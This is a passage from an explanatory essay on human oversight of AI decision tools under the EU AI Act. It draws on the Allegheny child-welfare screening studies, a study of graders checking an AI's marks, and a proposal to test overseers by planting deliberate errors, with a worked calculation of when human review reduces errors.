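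After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault made it miscalculate some inputs and show screeners wrong scores. Researchers could later work out the correct scores and compare how screeners responded to right and wrong ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Screeners' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

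*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions. If the algorithm's scores alone had determined which cases went to investigation, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said that they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information the tool didn't have. Their effect on accuracy was less clear.

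The Associated Press reported related figures from the same research group in 2022. Among children reported for neglect in roughly the tool's first two years, its scores marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for a "mandatory" investigation. Screeners disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

The 20 points describe a hypothetical system. County officials objected that they had designed the tool to support screeners and had never let it decide alone. That objection is fair when the figure is used to criticise the county, but the comparison is still the right one for judging what the screeners contributed. It can't show whether families were better off than before the tool arrived. A 2019 evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers found modest benefits on that question. Screeners identified somewhat more of the children who needed help,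 and the racial gap in the cases that the county opened narrowed a little.

Later work has been more critical of the tool itself. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues argue that the tool's designers made policy through choices that looked technical, such as which records to count against a family. A screener can override a single score but can't change those choices. This supports Green's view that someone has to examine a tool before an agency adopts it, however good its users are.

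The hotline studies also have limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell that a score was wrong, but not whether a particular child was in danger. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the screeners investigated the right families.

The screeners probably succeeded because they had information the tool lacked. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, and they could look into the family's records themselves. The recruiter at the hospital usually reads the same CV that the program scored, so is probably less likely to notice when a score is wrong. Reviewers of text are more like the screeners if they can see something the classifier wasn't given, such as the rest of a conversation, or can phone the applicant.

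### What an overseer needs

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight offer a way to tell in advance whether an overseer is in a position to succeed. All four are necessary, so strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. The AI Act covers them unevenly:

| Condition | What the hospital's recruiter needs | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to invite somebody the program rejected | Override and stop functions; authority |
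| Access to the relevant facts | The application, the job's requirements and the program's known weaknesses | Information about the system; competence and training |
| Self-control | Enough rest and time to stay attentive | Awareness of automation bias; support |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to find the program's mistakes | None |

A law can hardly order people to care about their work, but employers influence whether they do. If the hospital pays its recruiter by the number of applications processed, every override costs the recruiter money. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) recalls a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They knew how to do the work but no longer wanted to do it themselves.

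In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how motivation can fail even among willing people. They asked 12 experienced graders, in groups of three, to oversee an AI that had marked answers from a programming or psychology course. Each grader had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every answer again and comparing the result with the AI's, but soon found they did not have enough time. They then tried to be selective. Some checked answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do badly, and others looked for students who might fail because of a mistake. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

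Many participants felt bored, frustrated or useless. One looked for answers that had received too many points and felt guilty about lowering students' marks. Another looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and found the work more pleasant. This suggests that overseers may correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other, which would bias the results even if each correction were right.

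In a second session, the groups designed their ideal screen. They wanted to sort answers, see where the AI was least confident and share odd cases with colleagues. Two groups left out a button for accepting each mark because it would have drawn them back into grading everything. Without the button, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. This may be sensible if there are only 15 seconds for each answer.

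Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, such as giving overseers varied work and showing them what their corrections achieved. But they didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes people found, and making the work more pleasant might not reduce the number missed. The 12 participants were also from universities, and full-time examiners may want different things.

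### Testing overseers with planted errors

The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they do not predict how many mistakes a particular person will catch. While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter proposed making tests of oversight compulsory. The simplest test compares the results with human oversight to those the system would have produced by itself. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials as part of the assessment that high-risk systems must pass before sale. The final Article 14 does not require tests of oversight or randomised trials.

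Organisations can run a cheaper test by planting errors, as airports already do. Airport software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The hospital could mix applications with deliberately wrong scores in with the real ones and count how many the recruiter corrects.

The test also has to include correct scores, because a recruiter who overrides everything would catch every planted error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make this point in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, which treats oversight as a problem of telling signals from noise. Two rates matter: the share of wrong labels that the person corrects, and the share of right labels that the person spoils. For yes-or-no labels, the person reduces the number of errors only if

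classifier's error rate > share of right labels spoiled / (share of wrong labels corrected + share of right labels spoiled)

Suppose the recruiter corrects 80% of wrong labels but wrongly changes 10% of right ones. The recruiter's review then reduces errors only if the program's error rate is above 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 11%. If the program gets 200 of 1,000 applications wrong, the recruiter corrects 160 and introduces 80 new errors, so the total falls from 200 to 120. If a better program gets only 50 wrong, the recruiter corrects 40 but introduces 95, and the total rises from 50 to 105. Because a recruiter who reduces one program's errors can increase those of its successor, the hospital would need to repeat the test after a major update.

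Planted errors also save time. If the program is wrong once in 100 applications, the hospital would have to check 5,000 applications carefully to find 50 natural mistakes, but it can plant 50 in a few weeks. With only 50 errors, the true detection rate of a recruiter who catches 40 could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so small differences between recruiters are weak evidence that one is better than another.

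People find errors more easily when they are common, so a test with many planted errors will make overseers look better than they are in ordinary work. In a laboratory task similar to baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If an organisation plants errors all year, though, it may also keep its overseers more alert.

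The planted errors must also be realistic. A nurse's CV with a score meant for a plumber is too easy to spot, so it would be better to use real mistakes the program made in the past. Overseers should know that the organisation plants errors, and somebody must remove the fake cases before they affect a real applicant. Planting errors also makes it easier to give overseers feedback, which improved people's decisions in the research Walter describes, where explanations did not. A recruiter rarely learns whether a rejected nurse would have been good at the job, but can hear about a planted error the same day.

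Discrimination needs a different test, because one wrong score rarely reveals a pattern. The hospital could give its recruiters practice vacancies in which the program ranks equally qualified women below men, and see how many women they invite. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory program about as readily as a fair one, so an employer has little reason to assume that its own recruiters would notice discrimination.

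If the overseers fail, Walter would have the law limit or prohibit human oversight of that system. A provider of a high-risk system won't have that option once Article 14 applies. The provider could change the form of oversight, such as by having people audit samples and hear appeals instead of confirming every decision. If that fails too, the better answer for a biased system is not to use it in its current form, as The Parliament Magazine's article suggests.
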